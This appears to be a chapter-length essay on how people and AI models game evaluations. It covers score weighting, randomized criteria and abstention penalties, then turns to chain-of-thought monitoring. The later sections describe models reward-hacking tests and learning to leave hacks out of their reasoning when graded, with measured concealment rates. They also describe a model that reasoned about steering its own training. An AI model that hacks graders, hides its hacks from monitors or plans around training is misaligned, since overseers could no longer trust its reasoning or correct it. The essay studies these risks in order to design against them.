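The official has to commit to this weight in advance, and he will be tempted to break the commitment. When forecasters believe the weight is 0.59, their scores are good enough to justify a weight of 0.74. By secretly using 0.74, he could cut his error from 0.29 to 0.26. If forecasters expect him to do this, they will game more, and he will end up back at a weight of 0.68 with an error of 0.32. He could publish the formula and have someone else calculate the fees, so that forecasters could check that he had kept to it.

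Commitment helps only if he is important enough to the forecasters to change how they behave. If they have fifty other clients who all like steadiness, they will go on hiding their revisions whatever he does, so he might as well use the weight that best fits the scores. Frankel and Kartik make the same point about colleges and admission tests. Each college would like applicants to put less effort into gaming the test, but if only one college ignored part of the result, it would mainly put itself at a disadvantage.

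The right weight also depends on how much forecasters game the score. If every forecaster games m times as much as in the example, the error becomes (b − 1)² + m²b⁴. With m = 2, the official would settle at a weight of 0.5 by repeated adjustment, but the best weight to commit to is about 0.42. Giving the score full weight would produce an error of 4, compared with 1 for ignoring it.

Gaming does this damage because people differ in how much they do it. If every forecaster raised her score by the same amount, the official could subtract it, much as an evaluator who knew Bob's movement penalty could work backwards to his belief. The advice can reverse if gaming ability is useful in itself, such as the ability to study for a test, which a college might value. In the example with m = 1, if a designer gives gaming ability more than about 38% of the importance in what he wants to predict, he should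 commit to a higher weight than he would reach by repeated adjustment.

### Keeping the criteria unpredictable

An evaluator could also leave people unsure which measure will count. Jeremy Bentham recommended this for civil service examinations in 1830, since candidates who don't know what the examiner will ask have to study everything. More recently, critics of hospital targets in England have proposed more randomness in how the health service assesses performance. Under a published formula, by contrast, some American law schools cut their full-time student numbers to raise median test scores, and some created make-work jobs for graduates to raise their employment figures.

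Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when unpredictability helps. In their model, an employer wants effort on two tasks. Each worker finds one task easier, but only the worker knows which. If the employer announces fixed rewards, at least some workers will put all their effort into one task, and offering a choice of contracts doesn't solve this. If the employer announces that a coin toss will decide which task earns more, workers who dislike risk will divide their effort between the two.

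For example, suppose an analyst has ten hours to divide between economic and political questions. She can earn £100 an hour on economics and £80 on politics, so she spends all ten hours on economics and earns £1,000. Then the employer doubles both rates but pays for only one subject, which he chooses by tossing a coin after she has finished. If she spends all her time on economics, she earns either £2,000 or nothing. If the value she gets from money rises with its logarithm, a common way to represent dislike of risk, she does best to spend five hours on each subject and earn either £1,000 or £800. Someone who finds politics easier would also divide her time equally, so the employer doesn't need to know which subject each analyst finds easier.

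The analyst now earns less on average and faces a new risk, so the employer may have to pay more to keep her. Ederer and colleagues show that a predictable scheme is better if the employer already knows which task each worker prefers, if workers aren't risk-averse enough to divide their effort, or if he doesn't much need both tasks done. An analyst who was indifferent to risk would still spend all ten hours on economics. They compare only simple formulas, in which pay rises in a straight line with each measure after the coin toss. A complicated predictable formula could in principle do as well, though workers might not understand it.

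The model leaves out other drawbacks. Two analysts who did equally good work can receive different pay because of a coin toss, and the one who loses may reasonably think this unfair. If the employer hides the criteria altogether, analysts also can't tell what to improve or check whether he applied them honestly. An examination avoids much of this with a public syllabus and secret questions. The institute could likewise publish everything it might assess and the chance of assessing each item, then reveal the draw afterwards.

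Choosing at random works well for written explanations of forecasts, which take time to read. If the institute reads a random tenth of them, analysts have a reason to write all of them carefully. But randomness doesn't help against a trick that works on every criterion. For example, if every reader prefers analysts who sound sure of themselves, choosing the reader at random won't stop analysts from gaining by sounding sure.

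### The price of saying "I don't know"

An evaluator also has to decide how to score someone who declines to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that getting this wrong is one reason language models state falsehoods with confidence. The researchers asked a leading model three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

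Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better on average whenever the guess has some chance of being right. A random guess at a birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. Developers who choose between models by these scores will tend to choose models that guess.

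Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, giving zero for an abstention, and stating the rule in the question. A model that has probability p of being right then expects a score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so answering is worthwhile only when confidence is above t. The table gives the expected score from answering at two levels of confidence.

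| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −3 | −1 |

The evaluator should choose the threshold according to how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold should be 75%. The evaluator can also ask the same question under several thresholds. If a model answers at 50% but abstains at 75%, the evaluator can infer that its confidence is between the two without asking it for a number.

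There is a close connection with the Brier score. Giving t points for an abstention, one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one creates the same incentives as the penalty. Suppose an evaluator scores an answer this way and averages over every threshold from 0 to 100%. A model with confidence c that answers whenever c exceeds the threshold gets an average score of

½ × (1 + y − (c − y)²),

where y is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The last term is the Brier score of its confidence. The average therefore rewards a model both for being right and for knowing how likely it is to be right.

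Forecasters need a different penalty for silence, because a probability already expresses doubt. Someone who knows nothing about a yes-or-no question can say 50% and be certain of a Brier score of 0.25, so an employer can fairly insist on an answer. In the earlier illustration with a movement penalty, a penalty of 0.45 for silence would be enough to make Bob report whatever he believed, though he would still shade the number.

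### What happened to the proposal in 2026

The proposal has since gained some experimental support. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, reports a test of it on four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The test used 4,326 factual questions and a simple method for reducing false answers, in which each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent.

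Under ordinary scoring, this method reduced errors but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who cared about the headline score would have rejected it. When the question stated how the evaluator would score errors and abstentions, the method improved the score for every model at every threshold. (With a threshold of zero, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Without the consistency check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A penalty sets the confidence below which a model should abstain, but the model also has to know how likely it is to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested this ability in 15 models and found that the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated.

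Kalai and colleagues hoped that a single model could do well at every threshold, as long as each question stated its threshold. Such a model has proved difficult to train. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), which attempts it with the same penalty formula, describes an earlier effort that varied the threshold during training but failed to produce a consistent strategy. Other researchers have argued that a single model has too little capacity to do well at every threshold at once.

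Some public rankings now take abstention into account. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) lists two, AA-Omniscience and FACTS, but finds that work on training models to abstain still tends to use right-or-wrong evaluation. It also notes that a system that never answers could top a ranking that penalises errors, without showing anything about what it can do. One way to exclude models that look reliable only because they seldom answer is to require a minimum share of correct answers. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that in AA-Omniscience results from November, Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

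### When the form of gaming is unknown

Frankel and Kartik's official knows how strongly forecasters will respond to his weight. A real official would have to guess, and some wrong guesses are worse than others. The table shows his error if he commits to the best weight for m = 1 or for m = 2 and the true strength of gaming is different.

| True strength of gaming (m) | Error at weight 0.59 | Error at weight 0.42 |
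|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 0.62 |

The lower weight is safer because it is somewhat worse if there is little gaming but much better if there is a lot. With a lot of gaming, the higher weight can be worse than ignoring the score. The error depends on the square of m, so uncertainty about m is also a reason to lower the weight. If the official thinks m is equally likely to be 1 or 3, his best weight is 0.39, slightly below the 0.42 he would choose if he were sure m was 2.

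He can also estimate m if he has scores from before anyone's fee depended on them. In the example, the variance of the scores rises from 1 to 1 + m²b² once fees depend on them. At a weight of 0.59, the variance would be about 1.35 if m is 1 and 2.39 if m is 2.

This still assumes that gaming grows in proportion to the weight, and some kinds probably don't. Deleting an old forecast carries much the same risk whether the reward is large or small, so perhaps nobody would do it at a low weight and many people would at a slightly higher one. An official who had seen only low weights would not see the increase coming.

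People may also game a measure in a way the evaluator hasn't considered. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained a language model to answer questions and state its confidence, and in some runs rewarded only the Brier or logarithmic score of that confidence. Before this training, the model answered about 9% of the questions correctly. Afterwards it answered none correctly, and its average confidence was about 5% under the Brier score and 0.5% under the logarithmic score. Its Brier and logarithmic scores were almost perfect, because it is easy to be sure that a bad answer is wrong.

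Both scores are proper, so they reward honest confidence in a given answer. They fail here because the model also chooses the answer. The formula that averages over thresholds avoids this particular problem by giving credit for being right. But nobody could know that this credit was necessary until someone noticed that the model could choose bad answers.

The other results depend on similar knowledge. To use Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the employer must know which valuable work he isn't measuring and how much of it a reward would displace. Ederer and colleagues' coin toss works only if the employer has listed the right tasks. Penalising wrong answers requires less knowledge of how a model might game the penalty, but the evaluator must be able to recognise wrong answers and abstentions. A model asked for a birthday might reply "sometime in autumn", which is neither clearly wrong nor clearly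 an abstention. If the grader accepts vague answers like this, a model can learn to give them.

An evaluator who can't predict how people will game a score can keep a second measure that he doesn't reward. In Frankel and Kartik's model, a score with no weight reveals skill perfectly, because nobody has a reason to manipulate it. If the institute pays analysts for their scores on one set of questions, it could also have independent reviewers assess a sample of their other work, with no effect on pay. If the paid scores rise while the reviewers see no improvement, the institute should suspect gaming, even if it can't tell how the analysts are doing it. It should then change the paid measure without penalising the analysts whom the reviewers rated badly, since penalties would give analysts a reason to game the reviews too.

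## Whether to train an AI system on the reasoning it writes

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, the *chain of thought*, often shows how they reached the answer, so an evaluator may already have a second measure that nobody rewards. A developer can grade the reasoning along with the answer, or read it without grading it.

The choice matters because developers train these models with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score by a shortcut that doesn't do the intended task. For example, a model that should repair a program may instead write code that recognises the grader's tests and prints the expected answers. Models often write openly about this in their reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*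 (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives "Let's hack" as an example. A developer may be tempted to deduct points whenever such a phrase appears.

### What a penalty on the reasoning strengthens

The model can avoid the deduction by hacking less, or by hacking just as often and mentioning it less. Training strengthens whichever change raises the reward.

Suppose an honest attempt at the repair passes the tests 40% of the time, and a hack always passes. Passing earns 1 point, and the grader deducts 0.8 points if the reasoning mentions a hack. An honest attempt then earns 0.4 points on average, a mentioned hack earns 0.2, and an unmentioned hack earns 1. At the start, 70% of attempts are honest, 27% are mentioned hacks and 3% are unmentioned hacks. In each round of training, each kind of attempt becomes more or less common in proportion to its average reward. Real training is much less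 regular. The table gives hacks as a percentage of all attempts.

| Round | Mentioned, with the penalty | Unmentioned, with the penalty | Mentioned, no penalty | Unmentioned, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 27% | 3% | 27% | 3% |
| 1 | 15% | 8% | 47% | 5% |
| 2 | 7% | 20% | 66% | 7% |
| 3 | 3% | 39% | 78% | 9% |

After one round, the penalty has worked to some extent, reducing hacks from 30% of attempts to 23%. By the third round, hacks have risen to 42% of attempts, but only about one in fifteen of them appear in the reasoning. A developer who counted mentions would think hacking had fallen by nine-tenths.

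This is selected gaming, so the model doesn't have to know about the penalty or care what anyone thinks of it.

Without the penalty, hacks are twice as common by the third round, so the penalty does reduce hacking for a while. But without it, the model still mentions nine in ten hacks in its reasoning, which lets the developer find and repair the tests it exploits. After that, neither kind of hack is rewarded.

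The result also depends on the 3% of hacks that the model could carry out from the start without mentioning them. If there were no such hacks, and training never produced any, the penalty would work as the developer intends, and about 95% of attempts would be honest by the third round. The danger of a penalty therefore depends on whether the model can do the unwanted thing without writing about it.

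Korbak and colleagues make a similar distinction between tasks on which a model needs to write out its reasoning and tasks on which it only tends to. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information passes through a limited number of steps before the model produces the next piece of text, so a long enough chain of steps has to go through the text. The written reasoning for hard tasks must therefore contain something that the model uses, although it may still leave out the incriminating part. Printing the expected answers to a test, however, may take little reasoning.

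Baker and colleagues at OpenAI gave an early demonstration of the problem in March 2025. In OpenAI's later summary, rewarding a model's reasoning for good behaviour could lead the model to omit incriminating thoughts when it misbehaves.

### A measured case at Google

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes figures from a training run in which this happened. Cheng (2026) quotes an abridged version of the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model, and it applied training pressure to the written reasoning as well as the solutions.

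Over the run, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. Anyone using those words as a proxy for hacking would have thought the model was improving. The 26% figure isn't a count of hacks, because honest solutions can also have these features.

Google also estimated the share of hacks that were not mentioned in the reasoning. It rose from 11.2% at the beginning to 36.4% at the end, so someone who relied on the reasoning to find hacks would have missed over a third of them by then. This share could rise even if the model hacked less often, because it measures concealment rather than the amount of hacking.

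These figures count different things (words, features of solutions, and hacks), so multiplying them together or using one to check another would be a mistake. For instance, the share of hacks that the reasoning mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, a much smaller drop than the 61% fall in vocabulary. The model may have described some hacks in fewer words, or used that vocabulary less often when it wasn't hacking.

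In a comparable run without visible reasoning for the grader to penalise, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions, but not that it caused the 26% rise in hacking features, since hacks can earn reward whether or not anyone grades the reasoning. It's also hard to know from one small run and one comparison how large the effect would be in a production model.

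### How much pressure does damage

Companies have put this kind of pressure on production models by accident. OpenAI had a policy against grading reasoning during training, but it found through a new automated system that graders had seen the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made a similar mistake with Claude Mythos Preview, in about 8% of training episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticised that mistake and praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding it, before OpenAI had disclosed its own accidents.

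OpenAI found no clear damage. Its graders gave similar rewards whether or not they could see the reasoning, and its measure of *monitorability*, how well an observer can tell what a model is doing, stayed fairly constant. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the grading made no difference to this measure. It did not repeat that of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accident had caused the reviewer. He still worried about rare admissions. Suppose that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the episodes where a grader could see its reasoning, and that the grader marked it down each time. Graders saw the reasoning in 1.5% of episodes, so this would affect 1.5 episodes in every 100,000. (The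 review's figure is ten times higher because of a multiplication error.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without any change in its monitorability score. The reviewer estimated a chance of about 3% that the training had suppressed such admissions.

A small movement penalty distorted Bob's forecast only slightly, but weak pressure can build up over many training episodes. In the simple model of training above, suppose that mentioning a hack lowers its reward by only 0.1%, and that there are initially nine mentioned hacks for each unmentioned one. After 3,000 rounds, unmentioned hacks outnumber mentioned ones by more than two to one.

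Real training may not compound so neatly, and OpenAI has some evidence that modest pressure is often harmless. It ran several experiments in which grading the reasoning didn't noticeably change the features OpenAI tracked, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of these experiments graded more samples than the accidents had affected in any released model. The Redwood reviewer found this convincing for those features. But a model might stop making rare admissions long before it starts to sound more confident, and nobody had tested that.

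### Pressure from grading the answers

Training can still affect the reasoning when developers grade only the answers. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same parts of a model may produce both, so training the answers to look good can make the reasoning look good too. Redwood Research calls this spillover, and thinks it may have affected OpenAI's models more than the small amount of accidental grading of the reasoning did. If the people who rate the answers see the reasoning, it can also influence their ratings, which a developer may then use to train a grader.

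Even a technique meant to keep training stable may have this effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, told models about weaknesses in a coding test and asked them not to exploit these, but the models learned to do so anyway. One training run included a KL penalty, which penalizes a model for writing text that the original version would have been unlikely to write. The reasoning no longer matched what the model did in that run, though it did in a run without the penalty. One possible explanation is that the original model, having been asked not to cheat, would seldom have written that it was about to cheat, so the penalty discouraged the admission. But this compares only two runs, and the researchers call the work preliminary.

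A developer might also reward short reasoning to save money. This can remove useful information even though the developer doesn't object to anything the model wrote.

### Models that need to write less

Some changes make a model's reasoning less useful to a monitor even when no one is trying to alter its content. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang, Low and colleagues examined two proxies for monitorability. The first is how much a model can do without writing any reasoning, and the second is *controllability*, or how well it can change its reasoning on request.

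Wang and colleagues found that models reason better without a chain of thought if the base model, the version before reinforcement learning, is better at predicting text. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text that other models generated can increase controllability. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but conclude from the two together that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

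The two proxies measure different risks. A model that can do more without writing has less need to mention a hack, so penalizing mentions is more dangerous. Controllability matters more for planned gaming, in which a model deliberately changes what it writes. A model could score low on controllability and still learn to omit hacks, because training can remove the mentions even if the model cannot do so when asked.

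Results on controllability have varied. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, tested 13 models on instructions such as writing their reasoning only in lowercase letters. The leading models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, and only slightly more often when told that their reasoning was being monitored. In one small open model, reinforcement learning reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten. The later study found that it can increase controllability, so the effect probably depends on the model and the training. Cheng noted in October that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on this benchmark than any current model, but nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

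The evidence that better base models need less written reasoning is more consistent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles results showing a strong correlation between how well base models predict text and how much their finished versions can do without a chain of thought. Other things improved along with prediction, so the correlation can't show that better prediction is the cause. But if the correlation holds, a developer can't avoid the problem just by leaving the reasoning ungraded.

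OpenAI's Astra may be an example. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, its reasoning is substantially less useful to a monitor than that of an earlier model, Sol. OpenAI attributes this to Astra's greater capabilities and says it put no direct pressure on the reasoning. Another possible explanation, raised in the commentary, is that Astra's training data included many descriptions of AI companies monitoring reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute has also been testing new models for the properties that make them monitorable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

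### Should developers leave the reasoning alone?

The main reason to leave reasoning unpenalised is that it can reveal problems that the answers don't. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes reading a model's reasoning as potentially far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. A developer can also use the reasoning to check whether another remedy worked. If he repairs a faulty test and the reasoning then mentions fewer hacks, that is some evidence that the model is hacking less. If he penalises the mentions instead, he should expect fewer of them whether or not the model's behaviour has changed.

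Korbak and colleagues caution that even here the developer can create pressure unintentionally. Suppose he reads the reasoning, fixes the tests that it shows a model exploiting, and trains a new model. Hacks mentioned in the reasoning no longer earn reward, but unmentioned ones still do. Over several training runs, this could favour models that hack without mentioning it. Fixing a broken test is still better than leaving it, but the developer should also look for hacks in the solutions themselves.

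They also don't think developers should rule out all training on reasoning. Some forms of it might make models reason more safely, or help with tasks whose results are hard to check. If such training greatly improved a model's behaviour and made its reasoning slightly less informative, they think a developer might reasonably accept the loss. But the developer would need to measure the improvement by some means other than the trained reasoning.

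A reasonable default is therefore not to penalise the reasoning a model writes, and never to treat innocent-looking reasoning as proof that the model behaved well. This is especially important when the model could have done the task without writing out its reasoning.

### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Developers can train a model on its reasoning without punishing admissions. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that gives reasoning a higher reward if it makes the model's output easier to predict than it would be from the question alone.

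For example, suppose a model hacks half of its tasks and nobody can tell which from the questions. If the reasoning always reveals whether the model will hack, it provides one bit of information, which removes all the uncertainty. If the reasoning never gives a clue, it provides zero bits. This kind of training rewards a model for mentioning its hacks, whereas the penalty encouraged it to leave them out. The method doesn't need a monitor to judge whether the reasoning is good or bad, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one.

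Bakker, Anwar and their co-authors tried this on models whose reasoning had become less informative through compression, training against a monitor, or training on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three cases. Monitors also became better at predicting unsafe responses from models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded.

These results show that some training on reasoning can be useful, but *Monitorability Is Trainable* leaves open how well the gains survive further training or attempts at evasion. The gains may also shrink as models can do more without a chain of thought. Reasoning can also predict an output well without causing it, since a model could settle on an answer first and then write an argument for it.

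### Rewarding a separate honest report

A developer could instead not train on the reasoning, and ask the model for a separate report after the task on whether it took a shortcut. The developer would reward this report only for honesty. OpenAI has worked on this idea, which it calls "confessions". Like the tram forecaster's protected channel, it requires that an honest admission not affect the reward for the task.

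For example, suppose a model states the probability that it hacked, and training rewards a low Brier score measured against an auditor's verdict on the solution. If the auditor recognises 60% of hacks and never accuses an honest solution, a model that has hacked gets its best expected score by reporting 60%. For a kind of hack that the auditor never recognises, the best report is 0%. This training teaches the model to predict the auditor's verdict, so a few thorough audits of randomly chosen tasks may teach it more honesty than many superficial ones.

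Now suppose the developer cancels the point for passing the tests whenever the model reports more than 50%. The model can keep the point by reporting 50%, which worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.01.

In one experiment, OpenAI trained a model on invented documents about tasks that an agent couldn't complete without breaking a rule. Some documents described a grader that rewarded secretly breaking the rule, and others described one that rewarded admitting failure. In later tests, the model's honesty depended on which grader it had learned about. This suggests that rewarding honest reports could make a model more honest, but also that a model might stop being honest where it expects dishonesty to earn more reward.

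### How a model's reasoning differs from Bob's record

A chain of thought that nobody grades is a little like private notes in which Bob wrote what he really believed. Grading it makes it more like another report, because the model, like Bob, can then be rewarded for a record that looks good.

The remedies differ, however, because a credible promise can stop Bob from shading his forecasts, but ending a penalty on a model's reasoning doesn't undo past training. Redwood Research warns that later models may inherit the problem if a developer trains them on the earlier model's outputs. Unlike Bob's employer, though, the developer can go back to a copy of the model from before the damage. Korbak and colleagues suggest considering this if monitorability declines during training.

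Models may sometimes plan around their training as well. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes a model that sometimes considered how its actions during training might shape future models. In one example, it considered how training might favour one forecast over another. A promise about how the developer will use a forecast could matter to a model like this, as it does to Bob, if the model has reason to believe the promise.

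Even honest reasoning isn't necessarily a belief path. Suppose a developer asks a model in April whether the tram line will open on time, and tells it about the failed safety test. The model writes that most new lines open on time, which suggests 75%, then takes the test into account and answers 40%. It had the test result from the beginning, so the 75% may have been a step in a calculation rather than a probability it ever assigned. It might also have answered 40% without writing any reasoning.

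The developer can check whether the model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. If he changes the failed test to a pass and the model still answers 40%, the answer probably didn't depend on that part of the text. Korbak and colleagues recommend such checks, but the checks can't show whether the text leaves out other things that affect the answer.

The developer could get something closer to a belief path by asking the model for a probability in March, giving it the test result, and asking again in April. These would still be reported beliefs, but he could score them when the question resolves and compare each one with the reasoning that came before it. If the reasoning supports 40% and the model reports 65%, he has found a gap that he could rarely see in a person.

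Training an AI system to write reasoning that helps readers predict its output wouldn't necessarily preserve this evidence. Readers could easily predict a report of 65% from reasoning that supports 40% and then states that the system will report 65%, but they could predict it just as easily from reasoning that supports 65% from the start.
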